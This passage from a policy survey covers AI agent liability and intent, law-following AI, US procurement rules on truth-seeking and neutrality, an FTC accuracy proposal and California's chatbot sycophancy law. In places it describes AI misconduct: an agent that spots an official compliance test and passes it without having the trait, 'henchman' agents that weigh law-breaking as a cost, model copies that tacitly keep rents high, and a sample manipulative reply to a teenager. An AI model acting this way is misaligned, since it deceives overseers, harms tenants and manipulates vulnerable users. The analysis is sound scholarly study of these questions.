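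In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think courts should not look for this difference inside the software. AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so a law that depends on intent might leave nobody liable. Under US copyright law, for example, a willful infringer can owe up to $150,000 per work, but they argue that a language model cannot infringe willfully.

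One proposal would borrow two methods from existing law. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, even where a human wrongdoer would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose. Otherwise, a company could lower its legal obligations by replacing an employee with software.

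They treat people and software differently because subjective standards protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a defendant charged with making online threats had some understanding that the messages were threatening. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of punishment. Software has no liberty to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear.

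This argument is convincing for the program but less so for the company. A developer that is liable for every careless falsehood about a politician may train its model not to discuss politicians at all, and users would lose accurate information too. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law generally protects speech to the same extent whether the focus is on speakers or listeners, but that doesn't remove the developer's incentive to make its model too cautious.

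The repair example is easy to decide under the objective standard. Ayres and Balkin cite a rule of US agency law that an agent must interpret instructions as a reasonable person in its position would. Any reasonable manager would realize that a landlord who wants prompt responses also wants leaks repaired. The agent's conduct was therefore unreasonable, whatever caused it, and the landlord is responsible for it.

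But the presumption of intent cannot distinguish bad faith from carelessness. If a software error had deleted the tenant's message, the damage would have been just as foreseeable, so a court would presume that the agent intended that damage too.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts instead examine how the system works. The goals it pursues would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. The system would remain property, and these substitutes would serve as evidence about the people behind it. A court would place this evidence in a causal diagram connecting the developer, the company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user.

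Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the software, the user can say the request was innocent, and the developer can say its product has many lawful uses. The diagram is meant to stop both from using the agent's autonomy to avoid liability.

Other scholars think that courts can find intent in software. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a set of factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine, without making the system a legal person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an intention consists largely of a plan or disposition to take actions that further an end and avoid those that frustrate it. On this view, intent is a kind of trait,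 so a court can look for it without deciding whether software has experiences.

An investigator could apply this idea to the landlord's agent by varying the repairs. If the agent promptly arranges repairs that are free under a warranty but closes requests for expensive ones, it is probably trying to keep costs low. If it closes both kinds equally fast, it is probably trying to respond quickly. The investigator would then look for where the goal came from. The landlord may have acted in bad faith toward its tenants if it rewarded the agent for avoiding expensive repairs, but it was only careless if it measured response times because they were easy to measure.

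Evidence about an agent's goals provides information that the objective standard misses, but it does not prove a human motive. The agent might find a way to save money that nobody wanted it to use. A landlord who hoped for fewer repairs could also choose a harmless-looking target and leave the agent to cut them. The objective standard therefore seems better for deciding whether to compensate the tenant, while evidence about the agent's goals is more useful when a court has to decide whether the landlord acted in bad faith.

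### Judging the developer's reasons

Developers' employees do have motives, so lawmakers could require good faith of the company rather than of the software. Lange applies this duty to a developer's power to change a model that people already use. The developer must use that power for purposes consistent with its relationship with users and with their reasonable expectations.

Lange imagines a developer that decides people are better off with an assistant that challenges them. The developer revises the assistant to push back more often, even though it expects people to use the product less as a result. It announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. The update overrides the settings of users who had customized the old version.

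The developer hasn't put its own profits first or hidden anything, so it has met its duties of loyalty and candor. Lange still considers the change a breach of good faith, because users never authorized the company to impose its own view of what is good for them. A trustee who invests competently and profitably would similarly breach good faith by choosing investments based on their own ideology.

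The duty begins when a user signs up, so developers remain free to choose the character of a new product. They may also revise an existing one to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect children, as long as that is their real reason. For changes based mainly on the developer's view of users' welfare, Lange recommends a more demanding internal justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. The developer should also keep a record of its reasons for regulators and users to review.

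A regulator could enforce this duty without a theory of machine intent, by examining the company's records and questioning its staff. If the landlord's agent had started closing repair requests after an update, the regulator would ask why the company had made the update. But companies make most updates for several reasons, such as cutting running costs and improving safety, and the regulator would have to decide which of them counted.

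Lange's version of good faith is also much stricter than Delaware's. The Disney directors won because they had not acted for an improper purpose, but Lange's developer is in breach even though it honestly tries to help its users. This strictness could discourage developers from making useful corrections. Suppose a developer makes its model less flattering because it believes flattery harms people. Lange could defend this change, since Lange holds that a flattering assistant already breaches the duty of candor. It is less clear whether Lange could defend making the model less willing to write students' essays. Lange offers the framework as a guide to how companies should organize themselves, and it seems better suited to that than to imposing penalties.

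### Agents designed to obey the law

Under the Disney decision, directors who deliberately have their company break the law act in bad faith, even if they expect the crime to be profitable. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a similar limit for AI agents, under which an agent should be loyal to the person it works for but refuse to break the law on that person's behalf.

"Law-Following AI" contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen," which are loyal but treat the law as a possible cost. Suppose a city fines landlords $2,000 if they fail to restore a tenant's heating within three days, and inspectors catch one violation in ten. The expected fine is $200 and a new boiler costs $4,000, so a henchman would help the landlord leave the heating broken, while a law-following agent would refuse.

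Earlier proposals for law-abiding AI assumed that programmers would translate particular laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so they want designers to give agents a general motivation to obey the law. This is close to a pure trait requirement. They note that an early draft of the EU's code of practice listed the opposite tendency, "lawlessness," among the propensities that developers should consider.

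The proposal is narrower than its name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, along with basic tort law. They accept that an agent might sometimes do something it judges may be illegal, and they are unsure when the requirement is justified outside high-stakes settings.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government. Immunity often protects the state and its officials from lawsuits, so the threat of liability does less to prevent abuse. Human officials may also refuse an unlawful order because of conscience or fear of prison, but neither would stop an agent trained only to follow instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone who wants to use an agent there to show beforehand that it follows the law.

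That demonstration would be difficult because a henchman obeys when disobedience would probably bring trouble for its principal, and failing an official test would bring such trouble. An agent that recognized the test could therefore pass it without having the required trait.

### Actual duties or a comparison with humans

Laws currently impose duties on people and organizations, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break one. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so, and describes two solutions to this problem.

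The "fictive" approach treats an agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. California's and New York's laws on advanced models use this comparison to describe some of the risks they cover. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would hold developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime when committed by an adult of sound mind.

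Under the "actual" approach, the law would impose duties on the agents themselves, making them "legal actors," which have duties but need not have rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for precedents for this status in existing law, including Spanish law. O'Keefe and colleagues justify imposing duties on agents with the example of a knife. People blame the stabber for a stabbing, but if a knife could recognize that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

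O'Keefe prefers actual duties in some cases, mainly because comparing agents with humans may not always work. Agents may soon be able to copy themselves, erase their memories, deal with hundreds of people at once and predict almost perfectly what their copies are thinking. Suppose two rival landlords let copies of the same model set their rents. The copies never communicate, but each keeps rents high because it can predict that the other will too. Price-fixing law generally requires an agreement, so human managers who only anticipated each other's prices would usually not violate it. But no human can predict a competitor that well, so the comparison provides little guidance. O'Keefe argues that lawmakers will need to write rules specifically for agents, and that the fictive approach cannot accommodate a rule that no human could break.

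But a legislature could address such a rule to companies. It could prohibit rival landlords from using copies of one model to set rents, or prohibit developers from supplying agents that coordinate in this way. Neither rule would require the agents to have duties of their own.

O'Keefe's argument about employer liability has a similar weakness. Under this doctrine, an employer is liable only if an employee has committed a wrong, so applying it to AI seems to require that an agent be capable of breaching a duty. But O'Keefe acknowledges that courts could use the fictive approach here too. For now, that approach gives regulators most of what they need, and a company pays either way. Imposing actual duties on AI agents would become more useful if comparisons with humans often failed. It would also make it easier to grant agents rights later, although O'Keefe takes no position on whether lawmakers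 should.

Critics worry that imposing actual duties on AI systems would help companies avoid blame. Ayres and Balkin insist that the people and companies who use AI are always the responsible parties. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would have their own obligation to ensure that agents follow the law. The concern is still realistic. Blycha and colleagues note that Air Canada, in the Canadian case about bereavement fares, argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument, but a statute that imposed duties on chatbots might make it more plausible unless the statute also stated that the company remained liable.

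Other critics think the proposal gives agents too few rights. More than 40 scholars discussed it at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge, and some doubted that giving agents duties without any rights would work (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). To judge fairly whether an agent had broken the law, a court might have to allow it a lawyer, an appeal and the usual defenses. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues accept this point but suggest that agents would still need far fewer rights than people have.

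### Unclear, unjust and conflicting laws

Lawyers often disagree about what a law requires, so an agent cannot always know whether an action is legal. One reply is that law is usually clearer than moral principles, the main alternative for training agents. Courts can also settle disputes about what a law means, while no institution can do the same for morality. In hard cases, agents could consult human lawyers, and the agents' own legal skills have improved quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that GPT-3.5 never scored above a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 received several A+ grades in 2025.

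An agent can be skilled in law and still face the question of whether to follow a law's words or its purpose. If a housing code required landlords to "respond to" heating complaints within a day, an agent that read it literally could send a message and leave the boiler broken. Designers would have to choose a method of interpretation, and their choice would affect every landlord and tenant whose dealings went through the agent.

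Regulators would also have to choose how strictly the agent obeys. The workshop report warns that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of traffic laws they support. Automatic compliance could also give rarely enforced rules an effect that legislators never intended. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly. This is sensible, but it makes the trait harder to define, because regulators would have to distinguish acceptable flexibility from a henchman's disregard for the law.

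The objection about unjust laws is more serious. In the 1850s, US federal law made it a crime to help people escape from slavery. An agent designed to obey it would have refused to book a fugitive's passage to Canada. O'Keefe and colleagues base their case partly on the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws. That argument gives no reason to obey a dictator's decrees, but it does not rule out obeying the fugitive slave law, which an elected Congress passed.

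Kolt and colleagues describe obedience to law as a lower bound that developers can supplement with other safeguards. An agent could then refuse a cruel but lawful order. But these safeguards do not help when the law forbids the right action. People have sometimes resisted unjust laws by quietly ignoring them, which would become harder if agents did most of the work and always obeyed the law.

The best reply is that an agent that decides for itself which laws deserve obedience could also be wrong, and could repeat its mistake in millions of cases. This is a good reason to require obedience to widely accepted laws, such as those against violence and fraud, but a much weaker reason to require obedience to every statute.

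Laws also conflict across borders. Suppose a user in London asks an agent to publish an article that insults the king of Thailand, which is legal in Britain but a crime in Thailand. If the agent refused every task prohibited by any country connected to the task, the strictest country's rules would apply to everyone. Kolt and colleagues list several other laws the agent could follow, including the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where the developer or user is, or where the affected people live. Courts already have principles for choosing between countries' laws, and an agent could apply them using location data and an up-to-date legal database.

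Those principles do not resolve every conflict. A court in one country may order a company to hand over data that another country's privacy law forbids it to release. Whether an agent releases or withholds the data, it will violate either the order or the privacy law. Its designers could instead have it stop and refer the matter to someone at the company, who can ask the court to change the order.

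## Truth-seeking and neutrality in US federal policy

The US government has written two traits into its rules for buying language models, neither of which is the obedience to law that O'Keefe and colleagues want from government AI agents. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows agencies to buy only models developed in accordance with "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a related policy for models that companies sell to the public.

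### The two principles

The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope. It attributes this to training that put "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Each principle consists of two sentences:

| Principle | Requirement | Whose conduct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | Be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis | The model's |
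| Truth-seeking | Prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty | The model's |
| Neutrality | Be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | The model's |
| Neutrality | Do not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them | The developer's |

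The first three requirements concern the model's behavior, so an official could check them without asking what the developer intended. The fourth depends on that intention. Suppose a model explains the case for a higher minimum wage more fully than the case against it, only because its training text did. The model isn't neutral, but its developer hasn't intentionally encoded a judgment. Now suppose the developer writes a preference for a higher minimum wage into the system prompt and publishes the prompt. The developer has arguably met the fourth requirement, because users can see the judgment, but the model's answers are still slanted.

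Under the order, vendors can comply with the fourth requirement by disclosing a system prompt, test results or a specification, which could include a published character document such as Claude's constitution. Disclosure does not excuse an untruthful model in the same way.

The duty falls on agency heads, who pass it on to vendors through contracts. If a vendor still fails to comply after a reasonable time to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for taking the model out of service. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a member of the public who thinks a government chatbot is biased cannot sue under it.

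### The file a vendor must supply

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, issued instructions in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. In the memorandum, OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". An agency seeking to buy a language model must request at least:

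- an acceptable use policy, which distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which often summarizes the training process, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox

An agency may ask for more information if its planned use calls for it, for example if the public will use the model. This can include system prompts, content filters, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests.

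An official buying a chatbot to answer the public's questions about wages and unions could request only the minimum file. The use policy might prohibit users from generating campaign messages. The card might report how often the model invented facts in a standard test, which would be some evidence of truthfulness. But the file may contain nothing about whether the model treats arguments for and against unions alike. The official could conclude that the vendor has documented its product and can receive complaints, but not that the product is neutral.

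Complaints are a poor substitute for tests, because a user doesn't see the answer that someone with opposite politics would have received. A model whose answers flattered each user's politics might get few complaints, even if those answers contradicted each other. Under the optional tier, the official would receive results from bias tests, but the vendor would have chosen and run them.

Vought tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to the contract, so that they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct identified violations. A vendor that promptly corrects each reported answer might therefore keep its contract even if the tendency that produced those answers remains.

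The memorandum does not require agencies to apply it to national security systems, though Vought encourages them to do so where feasible. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licenses, but agencies should still check these models before use. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### The Energy Department's contract clause

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to the department's contracting officers, includes a clause for new contracts that calls for much more than the minimum file.

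The clause defines a truth-seeking system as one "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations", and a neutral system as one that "will not systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint in its default behavior. Both definitions describe tendencies, regardless of what the developer intended. The word "systematically" suggests that one slanted answer would not be a breach.

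For truth-seeking, the contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote factual answers, which is a duty to try. But for neutrality, it must ensure that default answers do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint, which is closer to a duty to supply a neutral system.

The clause requires the contractor to test for systematic ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, and to verify each year that the system still complies. If the department finds a material failure, it can issue a notice and set a deadline for the contractor to correct the problem at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract. Neither the clause nor M-26-04 requires an agency to publish such notices, so the public may never learn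 of a violation that a vendor corrects.

Truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict under this wording. If someone asks whether human activity is warming the planet, the truthful answer is yes, which disadvantages the viewpoint that it is not. The clause does not settle which trait takes priority. A sensible official would apply neutrality to disputes about values and to questions the evidence leaves open. But a contractor worried about not being paid might prefer a model that is vague about settled facts.

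The letter applies only where AI is a predominant function of what the department buys. For now, it also excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories.

### Measurements of slant and honesty

Vought and the Department of Energy both mention prompt pairs as a way to test for bias. A tester asks a model for the same help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and one for looser ones, and compares the quality of the answers and the rate of refusals. A few pairs are not enough. Suppose a model refuses 2 percent of requests from one side and 6 percent from the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a tester needs roughly this many requests from each side:

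n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 370

Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One of its own models graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and willing to engage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent.

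A month earlier, OpenAI had tested its models with about 500 prompts, some neutral and some politically charged. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is compatible with the 89 percent for GPT-5 because most ChatGPT users are not asking about politics, so a model could slant a large share of its political answers and still have a tiny overall rate of bias.

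Human readers judged the models less favorably. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and both Democrats and Republicans noticed a slant. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

These tests can disagree without any of them being wrong. A model may write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favor one side when someone asks an open question. Readers' judgments measure perceptions, which may reflect what people expect a balanced answer to look like. An official could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model depending on the test. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies.

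Honesty tests raise a similar difficulty. The MASK benchmark (Ren and colleagues, 2025) establishes what a model treats as true when nothing is at stake, then gives it a reason to state something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest under pressure. A high accuracy score on a model card is therefore weak evidence of truth-seeking, because a model that answers correctly when nothing is at stake can still give a false answer under pressure.

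Broader research on testing also gives reason for caution. In a joint comment to the FTC, the nonprofits Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) cite a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. Bean and colleagues found that researchers often left what they were measuring undefined or used a contested definition, and rarely did statistical testing.

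### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

Executive Order 14319 says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private ...". But a second order in December 2025 directed the FTC to explain how federal consumer law applies when states require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which appeared in the Federal Register on July 7. Comments closed on July 31.

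The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the FTC's premise that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, to pursue what users ask for and expect. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accurate answers, within technological limits. A company that secretly steers its model toward another objective may be deceiving them.

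The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), another is a model that avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users. Motive is no defense, even if the developer was trying to comply with a state law.

The draft does not treat ordinary hallucinations, in which a model makes things up because of technological limits, as deceptive, but a company could still face liability for misstating how often they occur. Sayyed (2026) notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that a footnote also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect.

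Suppose one history chatbot gets 10 percent of dates wrong because it is a poor model. Another gets only 1 percent wrong, but its developer secretly trained it to make those errors to favor one political party. The first developer is legally safe if it has been candid about the error rate, while the second may have broken the law. The proposal therefore concerns what the developer intended and what it told people, and does not require the model to be truthful.

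Disclosure could protect the second company. The company would have to tell users, prominently and persistently enough to change their expectations, that the chatbot prioritizes something other than what they would expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. With adequate disclosure, the company could keep selling a slanted chatbot, much as a fiduciary can sometimes act despite a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent.

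The proposal was not final in early September 2026. Even a final version would have limited force. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to prove deception in individual cases.

The FTC would also have difficulty overriding state law this way. It argues that federal law displaces state laws that require companies to deceive consumers, and it singles out Colorado's AI law, under which developers may be liable for discrimination by their customers. Sayyed replies that a company could obey Colorado's law and disclose what it had changed, since the FTC accepts that disclosure prevents deception.

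### Whether a neutral baseline exists

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that no model would give accurate answers if its developer left it alone, although the word "steering" suggests otherwise. Initial training teaches a model statistical patterns in text, which contains falsehoods and covers only part of human life. Developers then train it to answer questions and behave usefully, partly by having people choose between possible answers. The groups quote Rozado and Tetlock (2026), who observe that even raters who represent society well are likely to reproduce its prevailing assumptions.

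The objection defeats any proposal to measure bias as distance from an untouched model. But a prompt-pair test doesn't need an untouched model, because it compares two answers from the same model. A deception claim doesn't need one either, if the company made a specific promise. A company that advertises "we never adjust answers for political reasons" and then makes such adjustments has misled its customers, regardless of how many other choices shaped the model.

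Deciding when two sides deserve equal treatment is harder. A model should not give equal support to the claims that the Earth is round and that it is flat, while a question about a marriage may have many good answers. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to verifiable facts, such as whether the system consulted the sources it was supposed to use or avoided data it was supposed to exclude. This would make enforcement much more reliable, but the theory would not cover most political slant.

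Some critics also reject the idea that correcting for bias makes a model less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that this idea contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. Suppose a model estimates how sick people are from their past medical spending. It will underestimate the illness of people who could not afford treatment, so correcting for that makes it both fairer and more accurate. Other corrections could reduce accuracy, as when an image generator changes the race of the Founding Fathers. A regulator would have to examine each correction to know whether it made the model more or less accurate.

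### Vague terms and political pressure

The FTC concedes in a footnote that it may be difficult to draw an exact line between what counts as bias and what doesn't. Sayyed argues that the FTC has not shown where consumers draw it either. The draft policy relies on marketing phrases such as "Like an expert in your pocket", which courts might dismiss as ordinary exaggeration. It also cites a report that, more than 90 percent of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on the answers, but they may also expect a model to balance accuracy with safety, legality and tone. Surveys could test what people expect, and Sayyed recommends that the FTC gather such evidence before finishing the policy.

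Companies also make different promises. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that xAI marketed Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A user who chose Claude for its caution would not necessarily feel deceived by a refusal that annoyed a Grok user.

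A vague standard lets officials target models whose political slant they dislike. Sayyed notes that the draft's examples, including "equity" and "left-wing ideology", all concern one political direction, and that its exemptions for safety have no clear basis in deception law. An undisclosed safety refusal also keeps users from getting what they asked for. The joint commenters warn that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. Companies might change their models to avoid an investigation, without any court reviewing the pressure on them.

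The objection has support across political lines. The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually defends business against regulation, attacked the idea of a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026). Sayyed proposes keeping the disclosure principle but applying it to any hidden objective, whatever its politics, if evidence shows that consumers expected something else and that the difference mattered to them. This would address the one-sided examples, but it would not stop an agency from investigating only its opponents.

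### The First Amendment

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to display, and how, as protected expression. It also said that the government may not "decide what counts as the right balance of private expression". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that a developer's choices about training are similar. They imagine an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer, which few people would accept as consumer protection.

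The Supreme Court has not decided whether the argument extends to AI. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person with First Amendment rights has made the relevant choice when a platform leaves it to a language model. A developer that deliberately trains a model to defend a political view has a better claim to be expressing something than one whose model is slanted by accident, so First Amendment protection might be strongest for the intentional steering that most worries the FTC.

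Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. This is a good answer when a company makes a specific false claim, as when the FTC acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. Sayyed sees no difficulty with that kind of case. The answer is much weaker when the FTC infers a promise of accuracy from a slogan and then has to examine the model's political answers to decide whether the company kept that promise.

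The First Amendment also limits disclosure requirements, because it restricts what government can force people to say. Courts more readily allow compelled commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, so a developer could probably not be forced to announce that it puts ideology ahead of truth. The joint commenters think a requirement to publish the system prompt might survive, since the text already exists and the developer would not have to characterize its own values. They cite a 2026 study by Neumann and colleagues in which 89 percent of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. But a published prompt would not reveal a slant that the model acquired in training.

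### The government as buyer and as regulator

The constitutional objections are weaker when the government spends its own money. An agency that wants a neutral assistant for its staff can specify one, just as it can ask a speechwriter for a nonpartisan speech, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. The joint commenters accept that Executive Order 14319 may well be permissible for models the government buys, but they object to the FTC applying similar ideas to models everyone else uses.

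A buyer can also tolerate a less precise standard. Under the Energy Department's clause, the two sides can discuss a disputed answer, agree on a correction and run the test again. A company accused of deceiving the public faces a legal penalty, so it has a stronger claim to know in advance what the law requires.

Federal purchasing power can also affect the private market. Executive Order 14319 applies only to the models agencies buy, but developers often sell the same underlying model to everyone. A developer that retrains it to keep a federal contract may change the answers that millions of other people receive. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government could not require organizations receiving funds to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded program. A rule that denied contracts to any developer whose public chatbot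 was "woke" might fail for the same reason.

The developer could avoid this by writing a separate system prompt for government customers. The neutrality the agency bought would then depend partly on a few paragraphs of instructions, and a later update to the underlying model could undo it. The Energy Department's clause requires contractors to give advance written notice of material changes to a model's architecture, training data or safety policies that are likely to affect its neutrality.

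## Sycophancy and emotional manipulation in chatbot laws

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. A chatbot that states only accurate facts can still be sycophantic if it approves of whatever the user wants to do. The tendency arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In 2026, California legislators tried to ban sycophancy by name in a bill on children's chatbots, but deleted the word two weeks before the Assembly passed the bill. We can use the successive drafts to compare a requirement phrased as a trait with the behavior rules that replaced it.

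### California's definition

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February 2026, and a parallel bill, AB 2023, began in the Assembly. Both covered "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis that the committee's staff wrote for a July hearing. That analysis and the committee's earlier one, *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), give the same two definitions:

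- **Sycophantic:** validating a user's "preferences or desires" when the "primary purpose or effect" is to increase engagement
- **Excessively sycophantic:** so sycophantic that it would probably do substantial damage to the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice"

The bills banned only the excessive kind, and only toward children. The duty fell on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available.

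The words "purpose or effect" combine a subjective standard with an objective one. A prosecutor could look for a memo in which managers asked for a more flattering chatbot, or could show that validating replies kept children talking, whatever the company intended. The effect test matters because a company can produce a sycophantic model by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

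The word "primary" is harder to apply. A comforting reply may both make a child feel better and bring the child back the next day, and the definition doesn't specify how to decide which effect is the main one.

The phrase "preferences or desires" leaves out beliefs. A chatbot that confirms a user's belief that they have uncovered a conspiracy has not obviously validated a desire. Yet the committee's analysis cites a December 2025 letter to AI companies in which 42 state attorneys general raised delusions as a major concern.

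The language about autonomy came from California's privacy law, which uses it to define a "dark pattern", a manipulative interface design such as a hidden cancel button. An investigator knows that customers looking for the button wanted to cancel, and can count how many gave up. But a person who asks a chatbot for advice often hasn't decided what to do, so the investigator has no original choice to measure the interference against.

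### A kind reply and a manipulative one

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that her best friend mocked her in front of the class and she never wants to speak to the friend again. A kind reply might be that this sounds humiliating, that her anger makes sense, that she doesn't have to decide anything tonight, and that talking to someone she trusts could help. A manipulative reply might be that she is right to cut the friend off, that nobody at school understands her the way the chatbot does, and that she should stay and tell it everything.

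The manipulative reply fits the definition of "excessively sycophantic" fairly well. It validates her wish to end the friendship, encourages her to keep talking and turns her away from people who might advise her differently. A prosecutor would still have to show that the reply was likely to impair her choice, and she might have made the same choice without it.

The kind reply validates her anger but not her plan, so it is arguably not sycophantic. But suppose the operator's data show that teenagers who receive kind replies return more often than those who receive blunt ones. If a court treated her anger as a preference, the reply might count as sycophantic because of its effect on engagement. It would then be legal only because it leaves her choice open. The definition therefore relies mostly on the clause about autonomy, its vaguest part, to separate kindness from manipulation.

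The bills also applied the name of a trait to single responses, but you can't tell from a single transcript whether "You're right to end it" is sycophancy or honest advice. To find out, you have to give the chatbot the same story from a girl who wants to forgive her friend. If it tells her that she is right too, it is probably agreeing with whatever the user wants.

### What became law

In April 2026, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained in its letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) that many of the bill's restrictions lacked clear standards. By July, the coalition was also objecting to the word "sycophantic", which it called pejorative, and to its definition, which it called subjective. It wanted the bill to prohibit specific, identifiable conduct instead. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the ban was too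 vague to obey and invited censorship. The committee's staff, who were broadly sympathetic to the bill, suggested that Padilla clarify the definition.

The legislature largely followed the coalition's advice. On August 17, the Assembly replaced both definitions with a list of acts, as shown by the successive texts published by CalMatters (2026) and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 10, along with others on children's use of the internet (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). AB 2023's two lead authors are coauthors of the new law. Adam's Law, as it is called, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after what a California Senate press release calls coaching by ChatGPT.

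The main duties begin on July 1, 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from doing any of 14 things with a child, including:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest
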